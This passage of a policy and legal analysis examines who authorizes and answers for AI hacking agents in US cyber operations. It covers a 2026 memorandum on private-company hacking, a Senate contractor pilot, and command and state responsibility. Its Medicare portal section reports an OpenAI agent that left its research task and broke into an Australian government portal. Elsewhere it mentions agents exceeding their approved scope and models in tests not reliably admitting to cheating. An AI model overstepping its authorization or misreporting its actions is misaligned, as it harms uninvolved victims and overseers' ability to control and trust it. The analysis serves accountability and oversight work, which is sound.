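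An internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin working and gives the Pentagon until January 7 to send the President its choice of commander. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Secretary can delegate only the authority he holds, which for cyber operations is still whatever the President has granted for a particular mission. The command's approved mission statement is about unmanned systems and does not mention hacking, so these plans tell us little about who will approve an agent's work in a foreign network. The command could still matter if one of its drones carried software for breaking into enemy networks, since two four-star headquarters might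 then claim the authority to approve the software's use.

### Drone strikes from 2013 to 2025

Presidents have changed the approval level for drone strikes several times, so these strikes are a useful test of whether technology determines that level. The table covers counterterrorism strikes outside recognized war zones. The first two policies are public in redacted form, and the rest of the information comes mostly from press reports.

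| Year | Who approved | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | Heads of agencies, after senior officials from across the government had agreed on the person to target. Disagreements went to the President | Toward the White House |
| 2017, Trump | The President approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose strikes within it | Down |
| 2021, Biden | The White House had to approve strikes, under temporary rules | Up |
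| 2022, Biden | The President approved the people whom forces could target | Stayed high |
| 2025, Trump | Commanders got more freedom to order strikes and raids, according to CBS News | Down |

Approval for drone strikes moved down the chain of command in 2017, back up in 2021 and down again in 2025 because Presidents disagreed about how much risk to civilians and diplomacy they would accept in return for more strikes, not because the drones' speed changed. Offensive cyber operations have a similar history so far. NSPM-13 moved approval down in 2018, and the 2022 revision gave the White House an earlier view of the Pentagon's plans.

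Presidents have also set approval levels by geography. In 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which let the regional commander order strikes there under looser rules. A cyber version could let lower-level commanders approve operations inside a listed military network and require higher-level approval everywhere else, though an AI agent can leave a network much more easily than a drone can leave a designated area.

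The comparison has limits. Drone crews often watched a person for days before a strike, so a committee had time to meet, but some cyber operations will not allow that much time. Strikes were also few enough for officials to read a file on each, which is largely why President Biden could bring the decisions back to the White House within weeks of taking office. No White House staff could review 1,200 decisions an hour, so a President who wanted to reverse a delegation to teams running hundreds of agents would first have to cut the number of agents or decisions.

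## Private companies acting under the August 2026 memorandum

NSPM-13 is secret, so outsiders cannot check how its delegation would apply to an AI agent, but they can check a newer grant of authority. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that brings vetted American companies into government hacking operations against foreign criminals. The White House published the text as *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), except for a classified annex on the workflow and the framework for judging targets. The memorandum doesn't mention AI, and Just Security points out that nothing in it excludes AI agents.

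Suppose a group runs fake investment sites from four rented servers in Southeast Asia. An American company proposes to send an AI agent to copy the group's records and then disable the servers.

### Two directors and a written approval

The National Coordination Center, part of a law enforcement network called the Homeland Security Task Force, is to run the program. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security each choose one executive director. Each may approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other. The Pentagon's role is deconfliction, which it shares with the State Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies.

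A company must sign a contract with one of the two departments and pass vetting of its skill, past operations, facilities and staff. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. None of the listed vetting standards concerns software, though the directors may add others. The program reviews each company at least once a year, and a company could replace the model behind its agent several times between reviews.

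The directors must review every "cyber operations package" and approve it in writing before the company acts. On paper this is stricter than anything public about NSPM-13, because the memorandum does not provide for the directors to delegate the task to subordinates. But it doesn't define how much a package may cover. If a package covered "the group's servers" and the agent found a fifth server, it would be unclear whether the approval included that server, as it would be with a loosely worded military approval. The memorandum calls for standard templates for identifying targets, so the directors could prevent this ambiguity by requiring an address for every machine.

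Agents could also swamp the directors with proposals. If companies' agents drafted 200 packages a day and each director spent half an hour on each, each director would need 100 hours a day to read them. The memorandum tells the Center to use automation where appropriate, but only within its other requirements, so software could sort the packages but not sign them. The directors might still end up signing packages based on software's summaries. The Contrarian's opinion article *Trump Just Gave Corporations a License to Hack* asks whether the safeguards will remain rigorous after the 50th operation, and at 200 packages a day the directors would receive the 50th proposal on the first morning.

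Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, doubts that the program can be fast and still keep companies from interfering with the government's own operations. He imagines a company's attack ruining a Justice Department case just before an indictment, according to the institute's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). AI agents would shorten the hacking but not the consultation.

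### Surveillance and effects

The memorandum allows surveillance operations and cyber effects operations. In a surveillance operation, the hackers enter a system without permission, mainly to collect information, and try to stay unnoticed. They may manipulate or briefly disrupt the system if they do not intend physical effects or a loss of usability. A cyber effects operation is defined by its outcome instead of the hackers' intent, and includes any operation that "results in" one of the effects PPD-20 listed, from manipulation to destruction.

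With a careful human team the two tests will usually agree, but an agent could more easily make them disagree. Suppose the directors have approved only the copying of records, and the agent switches off a server's security software to stay hidden, which crashes the server. Nobody at the company intended the crash, so a lawyer could still call the operation surveillance. But the result fits the definition of an effects operation, which the directors never approved. The directors could avoid this by listing what an agent may change during surveillance, perhaps only its own files.

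The memorandum also allows surveillance that gathers information for later effects operations, so a company could copy the records under one approval and seek another before disabling the servers.

### Groups with possible links to a government

The memorandum permits operations against any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against the American government, Americans or American interests. It excludes groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials must assume that neither exclusion applies unless "clear intelligence exists" to the contrary. The memorandum does not define cyber-enabled crime, and Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, complained that it sets no clear limits on what counts.

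Because of the word "wholly", a group that takes some orders from a government still qualifies as a target. American authorities have accused several Southeast Asian politicians of profiting from scam centers and protecting them, and *Private Sector Hackers*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, asks when such protection makes a group state-controlled. Under the memorandum's wording, protection alone probably would not, so the investment group would remain a target even if a minister were sheltering it. Russia's government is thought to tolerate many Eastern European gangs, and some Chinese and Iranian state hackers commit crimes on the side, according to The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad*, which cites Politico. An agent that recognized these hackers by their tools might not be able to tell their official work from their private crimes.

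If an agent identified the group, it would need to establish that the servers belong to the group, that the group commits crimes against Americans, and that no government wholly directs it. The presumption helps only with the last. If the agent reports "no known state link," the company has learned little, because it cannot search classified intelligence. If the agent missed a link, the intelligence agencies could correct the mistake during deconfliction, before the directors approve anything. But if the agent moved to another group's server during the operation, nobody would have asked the agencies about that group.

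The presumption would also let more mistakes through as agents found more groups. Suppose governments secretly run 10 percent of the groups that companies propose, and American intelligence has clear evidence of this for 60 percent of those. About one state-run group would pass as independent if companies proposed 30 groups, and about 12 would if they proposed 300. The share of state-run groups missed could be higher in practice, since agents would be most useful for finding groups that nobody has studied, where clear intelligence is least likely to exist.

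Companies may have a financial reason to find more groups, because they propose the operations and may make commercial agreements to receive tips from other businesses. CyberScoop's *Trump turns to private sector in offensive hacking operations memo* (2026) quotes Jason Kikta, a former Cyber Command official, calling the arrangement "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats". His criticism is a prediction, since the contracts' payment terms are not public. He also called it "farcical" to think that companies could identify attackers better than the National Security Agency, and that objection would apply equally to a company's agent.

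### Deaths, injuries and uses of force

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "Critical Outcomes". The list is shorter than PPD-20's "significant consequences", which also covered serious economic and diplomatic harm. Stopping a foreign bank's payments for a day might therefore not count as a Critical Outcome if an agent did it, although the directors could still refuse the operation under the rules for weighing other government interests.

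The word "likely" limits risk less well when there are many operations. If 100 operations each carried a 2 percent chance of killing somebody, none would be likely to cause a death, so all 100 could pass. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one death would be 87 percent.

Another weakness is that the memorandum requires only immediate notice from a company that comes to believe an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome. By contrast, a company that discovers an operation has exceeded its approved limits must stop, limit the data it keeps and notify the Center. After giving notice of a possible Critical Outcome, a human team would presumably pause while it waited for an answer, but an agent might disable the servers in the meantime unless the company had programmed it to stop when the company gave notice.

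### Federal control as the legal basis

The program's defenders argue that it is lawful because the government controls it. The White House describes the companies as helping under the "direction, control, and authority of the U.S. Government". A victim that hacks back acts on its own initiative, whereas a company in this program would act under contract against a target that officials had approved. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, by the law firm Wiley, cites this difference and the written approval in concluding that the memorandum does not authorize hacking back. The companies would use the government's legal powers, including an exception in the federal hacking law that no court has yet applied to contractors.

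Bailey partly agrees. He said that the memorandum creates no new authority and cannot override the hacking or surveillance statutes, so the legal authority for an operation must come from the government's existing powers. The defenders' argument therefore depends on how much control the government has over the particular operation. Bailey added that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions without exercising any discretion. A company whose agent disables four listed servers with a locked tool could probably meet that standard. If the agent chose a fifth server itself, the government would have directed the launch but not that choice.

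The memorandum also requires "complete oversight and control" but does not say who would supervise an operation under way. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the directors may approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that government employees would do the hacking and companies would only propose and support it. Other clauses suggest that companies would do the hacking themselves, since the program is to authorize them to conduct operations and to make them stop any that go too far.

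If a federal employee launched the agent from a government system, that employee could watch it and cut its access. If the company ran it on its own machines, officials would rely on what the company told them, and the company might know only what the agent reported. The company's duty to stop begins when it "discovers" a problem, and that discovery could come days too late, as it did for OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

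### The operating procedures due in October

The memorandum gave the directors 60 days to write operating procedures, a deadline that Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* calculates as October 11, 2026. By early December, the departments had not announced the procedures, and no account of their contents had surfaced. Ten days after the deadline, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still described the Center as "recently directed" to build the program. The directors may have missed the deadline, or they may have finished the procedures privately, since parts of them must follow the classified annex. The memorandum forbids operations that don't comply with the procedures, so if the procedures don't exist, the program cannot properly approve any.

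It is also unknown whether the procedures address AI. The memorandum lists 14 requirements for them, and none concerns AI. The closest public statement comes from the FBI, which belongs to one of the two departments in charge. Its September strategy plans for agentic AI "subject to human review and legal controls", according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. That describes the Bureau's own tools and would not bind a company. The directors' first status report is due to two White House officials on February 8, 2027, and the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish it.

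In November the Center opened a Threat Disruption Center, which carries out an executive order from March and is separate from the hacking program. Companies there pause victims' payments, take down malicious web domains and ban scammers' accounts under their own terms of service, according to Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026).

### Eight safeguards for AI operations

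A Just Security essay predicts that the administration will be open to companies using AI agents under the program, partly because the Pentagon agreed in May to bring eight AI companies' technology into classified systems. This inference is reasonable. The essay also proposes eight safeguards, which the table compares with what the memorandum already requires.

| Proposed safeguard | What the memorandum requires |
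|---|---|
| Test each AI system on realistic, secure ranges before use | Vetting of companies, with no test of their software |
| Have senior officials certify that the system is fit and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and tell committees of Congress the outcome and reasons | Approval of each operation, with no approval of the tool |
| Monitor the system in real time | Reports that keep the Center "fully apprised", with no stated timing |
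| Build in ways for trained operators to constrain it or shut it down | A duty to stop after discovering that an operation has exceeded its limits |
| Keep detailed, tamper-proof logs | Reports on activities, with no mention of logs |
| Use AI only against targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | Any group that meets the definition, subject to a framework for weighing government interests |
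| Set stronger penalties for breach of contract, negligence or recklessness | Possible loss of the bond |
| Report more strictly when AI operations exceed their limits, including to Congress | Notice to the Center, which tells the Justice Department |

The directors could adopt most of these measures through the procedures and contracts, without a new memorandum. Certification would fill the largest gap, because the directors now judge a proposed operation without a separate finding that the agent can carry it out safely. The narrower target list would help with the presumption if it excluded groups whose links to a government are unclear, though the essay leaves that judgment to officials. To guarantee monitoring and shutdown, the program might have to forbid agents that work without a connection.

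### A Senate pilot under Cyber Command

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) separately proposes a pilot program in which contractors would break into foreign systems for the military, using their own equipment under Cyber Command's direction. Contractors already supply hacking tools, but only uniformed personnel may use them against an adversary, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). The pilot would let contractors gain and maintain access to a system but not damage it, whereas the August program includes damage.

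Charles Moore, the former deputy commander of Cyber Command, defends the pilot much as the administration defends its own program, by pointing to the "direct oversight and control" of military operators. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, said the military needs access to far more systems than Cyber Command can manage alone. Another former military cyber commander said in Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) that overseeing the contractors would take a great deal of attention from humans, not AI. If a contractor's agents broke into hundreds of systems, the military would need people to follow that work, and the pilot exists partly because the military has too few people.

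Moore also likes the pilot because a contractor with a good tool could use it at once, without a long acquisition process. But the Pentagon's legal review of weapons takes place before the military acquires them. If a contractor kept ownership of its agent, the Pentagon might never formally acquire it, and lawyers could disagree about whether anyone had to review it. Congress could settle the question by requiring a review before first use. A rule limiting contractors to gaining access would restrain an agent only if its tools could not also delete files.

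The committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 in July, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The pilot is planned to run from March 2027 to the end of 2030, according to *美상원, 민간기업에 군사 해킹 작전 허용 법안 추진*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that relays Bloomberg. In late November, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still working on a compromise bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. It is not publicly known whether that bill keeps the pilot.

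Congress passes a defense bill nearly every year, but this one faces unusual obstacles. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes disputes over total spending and military action against Iran, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill, supporters will have to propose the pilot again to committees with new leaders.

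## Who answers when an agent exceeds its approved scope

When an agent disables a machine that nobody approved as a target, different bodies of law determine whether a person is punished, whether a state is responsible and whether a victim is compensated. In the hospital case, the Secretary approves action against the traffickers' server in Mexico, but the agent shuts down a hospital's laboratory machine in a third country. Three different failures could cause this.

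| What went wrong | In the hospital case | Whose conduct investigators would examine first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent malfunctioned | The approval and the instruction both gave the Mexican address, and the agent shut down the hospital's machine anyway | The people who tested the agent and cleared it for use |
| The agent followed its instruction too broadly | The approval gave the address, but the operator typed "take the group's control server offline" | The operator, and whoever checked the instruction |
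| An official approved the operation too loosely | The Secretary approved action against "any server the group uses, wherever located", with no condition about medical systems | The official who signed, and the planners and lawyers who drafted the text |

If the approval was too loose, the agent did not exceed it, even if it did something the Secretary would have ruled out if asked, such as affecting hospitals. Subordinates can then point to the signed text, unless a commander signed an approval broader than the Secretary had delegated. In that case, the commander's approval was invalid before the agent started.

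"Malfunction" is a misleading word for what happens when an AI model ignores its instructions in a few runs out of every hundred. The model is behaving as it normally does, unlike a missile whose fin snaps off. After the scope failures in the 2026 tests, a commander could hardly call another one a surprise. If testers measured the failure rate beforehand, investigators should focus on whoever accepted that rate.

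### Commanders and operators

The military's usual charge for careless work is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect. They don't have to prove that the accused intended harm. An operator who left the address out of the instruction could face this charge if an order or procedure required the address. If nothing required it, the operator may have had no such duty, so a command that wants to hold operators accountable for their wording has to put that duty in writing before the first launch.

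Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes a commander criminally liable for war crimes that subordinates committed and the commander failed to prevent or punish. It fits AI agents badly because an agent cannot form criminal intent (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*), so there may be no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. War crimes also require an armed conflict, and much of Cyber Command's work takes place outside one.

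Where the doctrine does apply, courts have disagreed about how much the commander must have known. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers a commander who "knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the phrase "had reason to know", which its trial judges read as "should have known" in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The appeal judges reversed them in 2004 and set a narrower test. They rejected negligence as a basis for guilt and required that information available to the commander had put him on notice of the crimes.

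The same judgment held that, for commanders who order an attack, "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" and that the commander must have been aware of a substantial likelihood of a crime. Malik and colleagues also apply the remark about low risk to command responsibility. The test for orders arguably suits agents better, since launching an agent is the commander's own act. Under that test, a commander whose agent strayed in 2 of 100 test runs would be hard to convict, but one whose agent strayed in 60 would be in real danger of conviction.

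American practice on command responsibility is uneven. In 1946 the Supreme Court let General Tomoyuki Yamashita's conviction stand for failing to control Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his knowledge of their crimes was disputed. In 1971 a military judge told the jury that Captain Ernest Medina could be guilty over the My Lai massacre only if he had actually known what his soldiers were doing, and the jury acquitted him. Congress later wrote "knew, had reason to know, or should have known" into the law on military commissions, which try foreign enemy fighters. The Uniform Code has no matching offense, so prosecutors would have to charge American officers as parties to the crime or with dereliction. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, so Article 28 would rarely apply to them either.

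Under the Blaškić test, a commander who chooses an agent that stays in contact is easier to convict than one who chooses the silent kind the Army wants. If an agent reports finding the traffickers' software on a hospital's machine, that information is available to the commander even if nobody opens the message, whereas an agent that cannot report provides none. A "should have known" standard reduces this difference, because a court can ask why the commander chose an agent that could not report.

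### The Kunduz hospital strike

On October 3, 2015, an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew meant to hit a building several hundred meters away that Taliban fighters had taken. According to the redacted investigation that US Central Command published the following April, the aircraft had left early, without the usual briefing or a list of protected sites, and its data link failed in flight. Its targeting system pointed to an open field, so the crew chose a nearby building that seemed to match the description of the target. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the list of protected sites, but nobody matched the coordinates to it. The charity telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, but the gunship had finished firing by the time the headquarters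 realized the mistake.

The investigators found that some of the people involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. They did not call the strike a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative punishments such as reprimands and removal from command. None went to trial, and the charity's request for an independent international inquiry did not lead to one.

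No AI agent took part in the Kunduz strike, and the outcome was still a collection of partial faults, none of them criminal. Warnings about AI and accountability should use that record as their baseline, not an ideal court. But the Kunduz investigators could use recordings from the aircraft and ask each person what they had seen and why they had acted. If an agent had chosen the building, nobody could have answered for the central mistake. The investigators would have had only the failed link, the missing list and the unchecked coordinates, though those would still have supported reprimands.

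### The state

Exceeding an approval does little to excuse the United States as a whole. The UN's International Law Commission completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001, and governments and courts treat much of it as binding custom. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state. Cyber Command is an organ, so Malik and colleagues argue that it makes no difference who or what carried out the operation. They think lawyers rely too often on Article 8, which concerns private groups that a state directs and sets a strict test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States was not responsible for the conduct of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua merely because it had financed, organized and equipped them, and even selected targets and planned operations as a whole.

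Under Article 7, an organ's act remains the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The United States would therefore answer for the hospital's machine whether the agent malfunctioned, the operator typed a vague sentence or the Secretary signed a loose approval.

A contractor's agent is a harder case. Article 7 also covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, which may include those in the August 2026 program. If it doesn't cover them, Article 8 applies. According to the commission's commentary on that article, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not normally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The state is responsible, however, if it had effective control of the operation. The "complete oversight and control" that the program's defenders rely on would therefore also make the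 United States responsible for a company's mistakes.

Attribution doesn't establish that anyone broke a rule. Ney said in his 2020 speech that state practice did not show a general ban on entering networks in another country without consent, while several European governments regard some such intrusions as violations of sovereignty. Shutting down a hospital's laboratory is a stronger case for a violation than copying files. But the hospital's government would struggle to find a court to hear its claim, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case. The hospital's government could demand reparation through diplomacy if it knew which state was responsible, but the operation was probably designed to hide that.

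### Victims

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but its exceptions bar nearly every case of this kind. One exception covers claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that this exception applies to any injury suffered abroad, wherever the negligent act took place, so proving that an operator in Georgia typed the wrong instruction would not help the hospital.

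If the agent disabled a clinic in Ohio instead, that exception would not apply, but two others might. The government is immune from claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war, and from claims based on employees' judgments on matters of policy. Signing a loose approval looks like a policy judgment, so the clinic would have the weakest claim over the broadest of the three failures. An operator who was specifically ordered to enter the address had no such judgment to make, so the clinic could probably proceed with a claim that the operator failed to enter it.

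Suing the operator personally would not work either. If the Attorney General certifies that federal employees acted within the scope of their employment, the United States replaces them as the defendant, and the exceptions that protect it from suit then apply. Scope of employment is broader than the scope approved for an operation, and it can include assigned work done badly or in a forbidden way.

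The remaining remedy is payment at the military's discretion. The Foreign Claims Act allows claims commissions to compensate people abroad for damage from the armed forces' noncombat activities, ordinarily up to $100,000, and a peacetime cyber operation might qualify. After the Kunduz airstrike, the military paid $6,000 to the family of each person killed and $3,000 to each person injured, as expressions of sympathy rather than admissions of liability. A hospital cannot request either kind of payment if it does not know who shut down its laboratory.

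### Contractors and the hacking law

A company doing this work for the government depends on 18 U.S.C. 1030(f), under which the federal hacking law does not prohibit "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. The company has to show that its hacking was an activity of the agency and was lawfully authorized.

If officials approve action against four servers and the company's agent disables a fifth, the exemption could be read generously to cover the whole investigation, including mistakes. Search warrant law offers some support for this reading. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a search by Baltimore police who had a warrant for one apartment and unknowingly entered the neighbor's as well, because the mistake was reasonable. But the Court added that they had to stop once they realized there were two apartments. On a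 stricter reading, the exemption doesn't cover the fifth server because nobody authorized action against it. The August memorandum supports the stricter reading because it requires written approval of each package of operations.

The warrant case suggests a workable line. A company has a fair argument if its agent mistook the fifth server for a listed one despite sensible checks. If the agent correctly identified the fifth server and chose it because the group had moved there, the company can say only that its software exceeded its instructions.

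Losing the exemption would not make the company guilty. The main offenses require a person who intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or knowingly sent damaging code, and here the person intended to reach only four servers. Federal prosecutors would also be reluctant to charge a company over the government's own operation. Civil suits are a greater risk to the company. Since 1940, contractors have escaped liability for work that the government validly authorized, as long as they did not exceed that authority. In 2016 the Supreme Court refused this protection to a company that had violated explicit government instructions. If an agent exceeds its scope, its operator may lose this defense too.

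Foreign law is a further risk because section 1030(f) is no defense in another country's courts. American courts refused sovereign immunity to NSO Group, an Israeli company that hacked WhatsApp users for foreign governments, and a foreign court could treat an American company the same way.

### The dispute over an accountability gap

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability. War crimes generally require that someone acted deliberately or recklessly, and a weapon that chooses its own targets could do something terrible without anyone having acted that way. She proposed a law of "war torts", under which the state that used the weapon would be liable for the harm, whether or not anyone was guilty of a crime.

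Others hold that people must answer for the decision to deploy an agent. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual takes this position because it treats the law of war as binding persons, not weapons, and NSPM-11 likewise keeps commanders answerable for how their organizations use AI. Blycha and colleagues give this position the most support. Under negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible steps. An agent's unpredictability is therefore a known risk of deploying it and cannot excuse the deployer.

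A case with no warning tests both positions. Suppose the agent stayed within its scope in all 100 test runs, and the operator copied the address exactly. Suppose also that the agent had no communications link back to its operators, and the commander first heard about the hospital from a newspaper a week later.

On these facts, Crootof's prediction largely comes true. Nobody intended the harm, and no information reached the commander before it happened. The United States is responsible in theory, but no court can hear the dispute without its consent. Malik and colleagues agree that an agent acting at machine speed may give the commander no notice, and that the decision to deploy it establishes the state's responsibility but does not meet the test for the commander's guilt.

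Blycha and colleagues would reply that the commander knew before the launch that agents sometimes stray, and still chose one that could neither ask for guidance nor receive an order to stop. That is a good argument for negligence, and possibly for dereliction if a rule required a communications link or an expiry time. It is a much weaker argument for a war crime, because it rests on civil cases, mostly about companies and public authorities. If the commander followed every rule and took every sensible precaution, the argument fails, since negligence law does not blame people for careful choices that turn out badly.

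Some supporters of the deployment view compare launching an agent with laying a mine, for which the person who laid it plainly answers. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) shows where this comparison weakens, using the case of civilians who join in cyberwar. Official guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross treats a civilian who sets a booby trap as a direct cause of the harm, because that person has built the decision into the device. Saito and colleagues argue that someone who gives a group of agents only a goal has not built in the decision. The guidance would class that person with weapons makers and scientists rather than as a direct cause, a result they consider wrong. A commander's guilt doesn't depend on this test, but the same doubt arises when a commander sets a goal and the agent chooses the target.

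The two camps mostly address different remedies. Crootof's proposal would compensate the hospital but impose no consequence on the officer who could have chosen a safer tool. Holding the deployer to account might change that officer's next decision, but the hospital would get nothing from it. Kunduz is a reason to want both, since the military issued the reprimands and made the payments there at its own discretion.

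### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia has produced the fullest public record of an agent leaving its task. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency by email that the model had made the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, with no account or password.

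OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company first told someone in Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

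Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also thought staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, according to the Information Age article.

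Nobody has faced a penalty in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's summary, the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia's basic offense of unauthorized access requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorized. On the public record, no one at OpenAI knew until August, so a prosecutor would face the difficulty that Crootof described for weapons.

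The Australian government's answer is closer to the deployment view. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty to report. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in October that notifying anyone was at their discretion. The government also has not defined how much a company must have known or how careless it must have been, according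 to Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*. California is already trying a similar theory in court. Its November 16 suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, Blycha and colleagues report.

The public record does not show which of the three failures occurred, and more than one probably did. OpenAI maintains that the model took actions the company "had not authorised". The agent malfunctioned if it ignored instructions not to get around access controls, but if it was only told to find the figures, it interpreted a broad instruction broadly. Somebody also approved running a model without the usual safeguards on a task that gave it access to the open internet, which looks like loose approval whatever the instructions were.

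### What logs would have to show

An investigator needs records from before the launch as well as during the operation.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The approval and the exact instruction given to the agent | Whether the approval was loose, or the instruction went beyond it |
| The model version, tools, passwords and network limits at launch | Whether the command used the agent that lawyers had reviewed, with its restrictions working |
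| The test results that the commander had seen | Whether the commander could have foreseen this kind of failure |
| Every action, with its time and the machine it affected | Where the agent left its scope, and whether anyone could have stopped it |
| Messages sent home, and when people opened them | What information was available to the commander |

Current practice leaves out part of the first two rows. Saito and colleagues find that none of the technical governance tools they reviewed records how much a person had fixed when launching an agent and how much the agent decided later. They treat this gap as important because the legal classification depends on that division. Blycha and colleagues add that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under whose legal authority it acted or whether that person had the authority to give. Malik and colleagues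 note that no record of who authorized the Stuxnet operation has become public in the 16 years since its discovery.

The table deliberately omits the agent's own account. The actions of AI hacking agents are hard to explain even afterward, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026), and in the British tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating. A log should therefore come from software that the agent cannot alter.

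Logs also help only if somebody reads them. OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach from the first day but did not notice the breach for weeks. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Kwon told the inquiry that an alarm now sounds when a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't, and that the alarm had let the company report another intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

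Accountability also depends on who keeps the logs. OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while Edison's article lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The article is a weak source, but to check it, an outsider would need records from the company whose agent broke in or from the portal. After a military operation, the command would hold the logs, which would probably be classified, and the hospital would have only what remained on its machine.

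If an agent erases itself and rarely transmits, only the evidence in the first three rows may survive. An investigator could still recognize a loose approval or a vague instruction, since people write both before launch. If the approval and instruction were sound and the hospital's machine went down anyway, the investigator might not be able to tell whether the agent mistook the machine for the approved server or recognized it as a hospital's and continued.

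## Notifying Congress within 48 hours

Congress is one of the few bodies outside the military with a legal right to learn what an agent did in an operation, mainly through section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress passed section 395 in December 2017, eight months before President Trump signed NSPM-13.

### Who must notify whom

The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing of any sensitive military cyber operation "promptly" and "no later than 48 hours following such operation". These committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of the House and the Senate. The provision doesn't require advance notice or let the committees stop an operation. It also doesn't list what a notice must contain, so a very short one might satisfy it.

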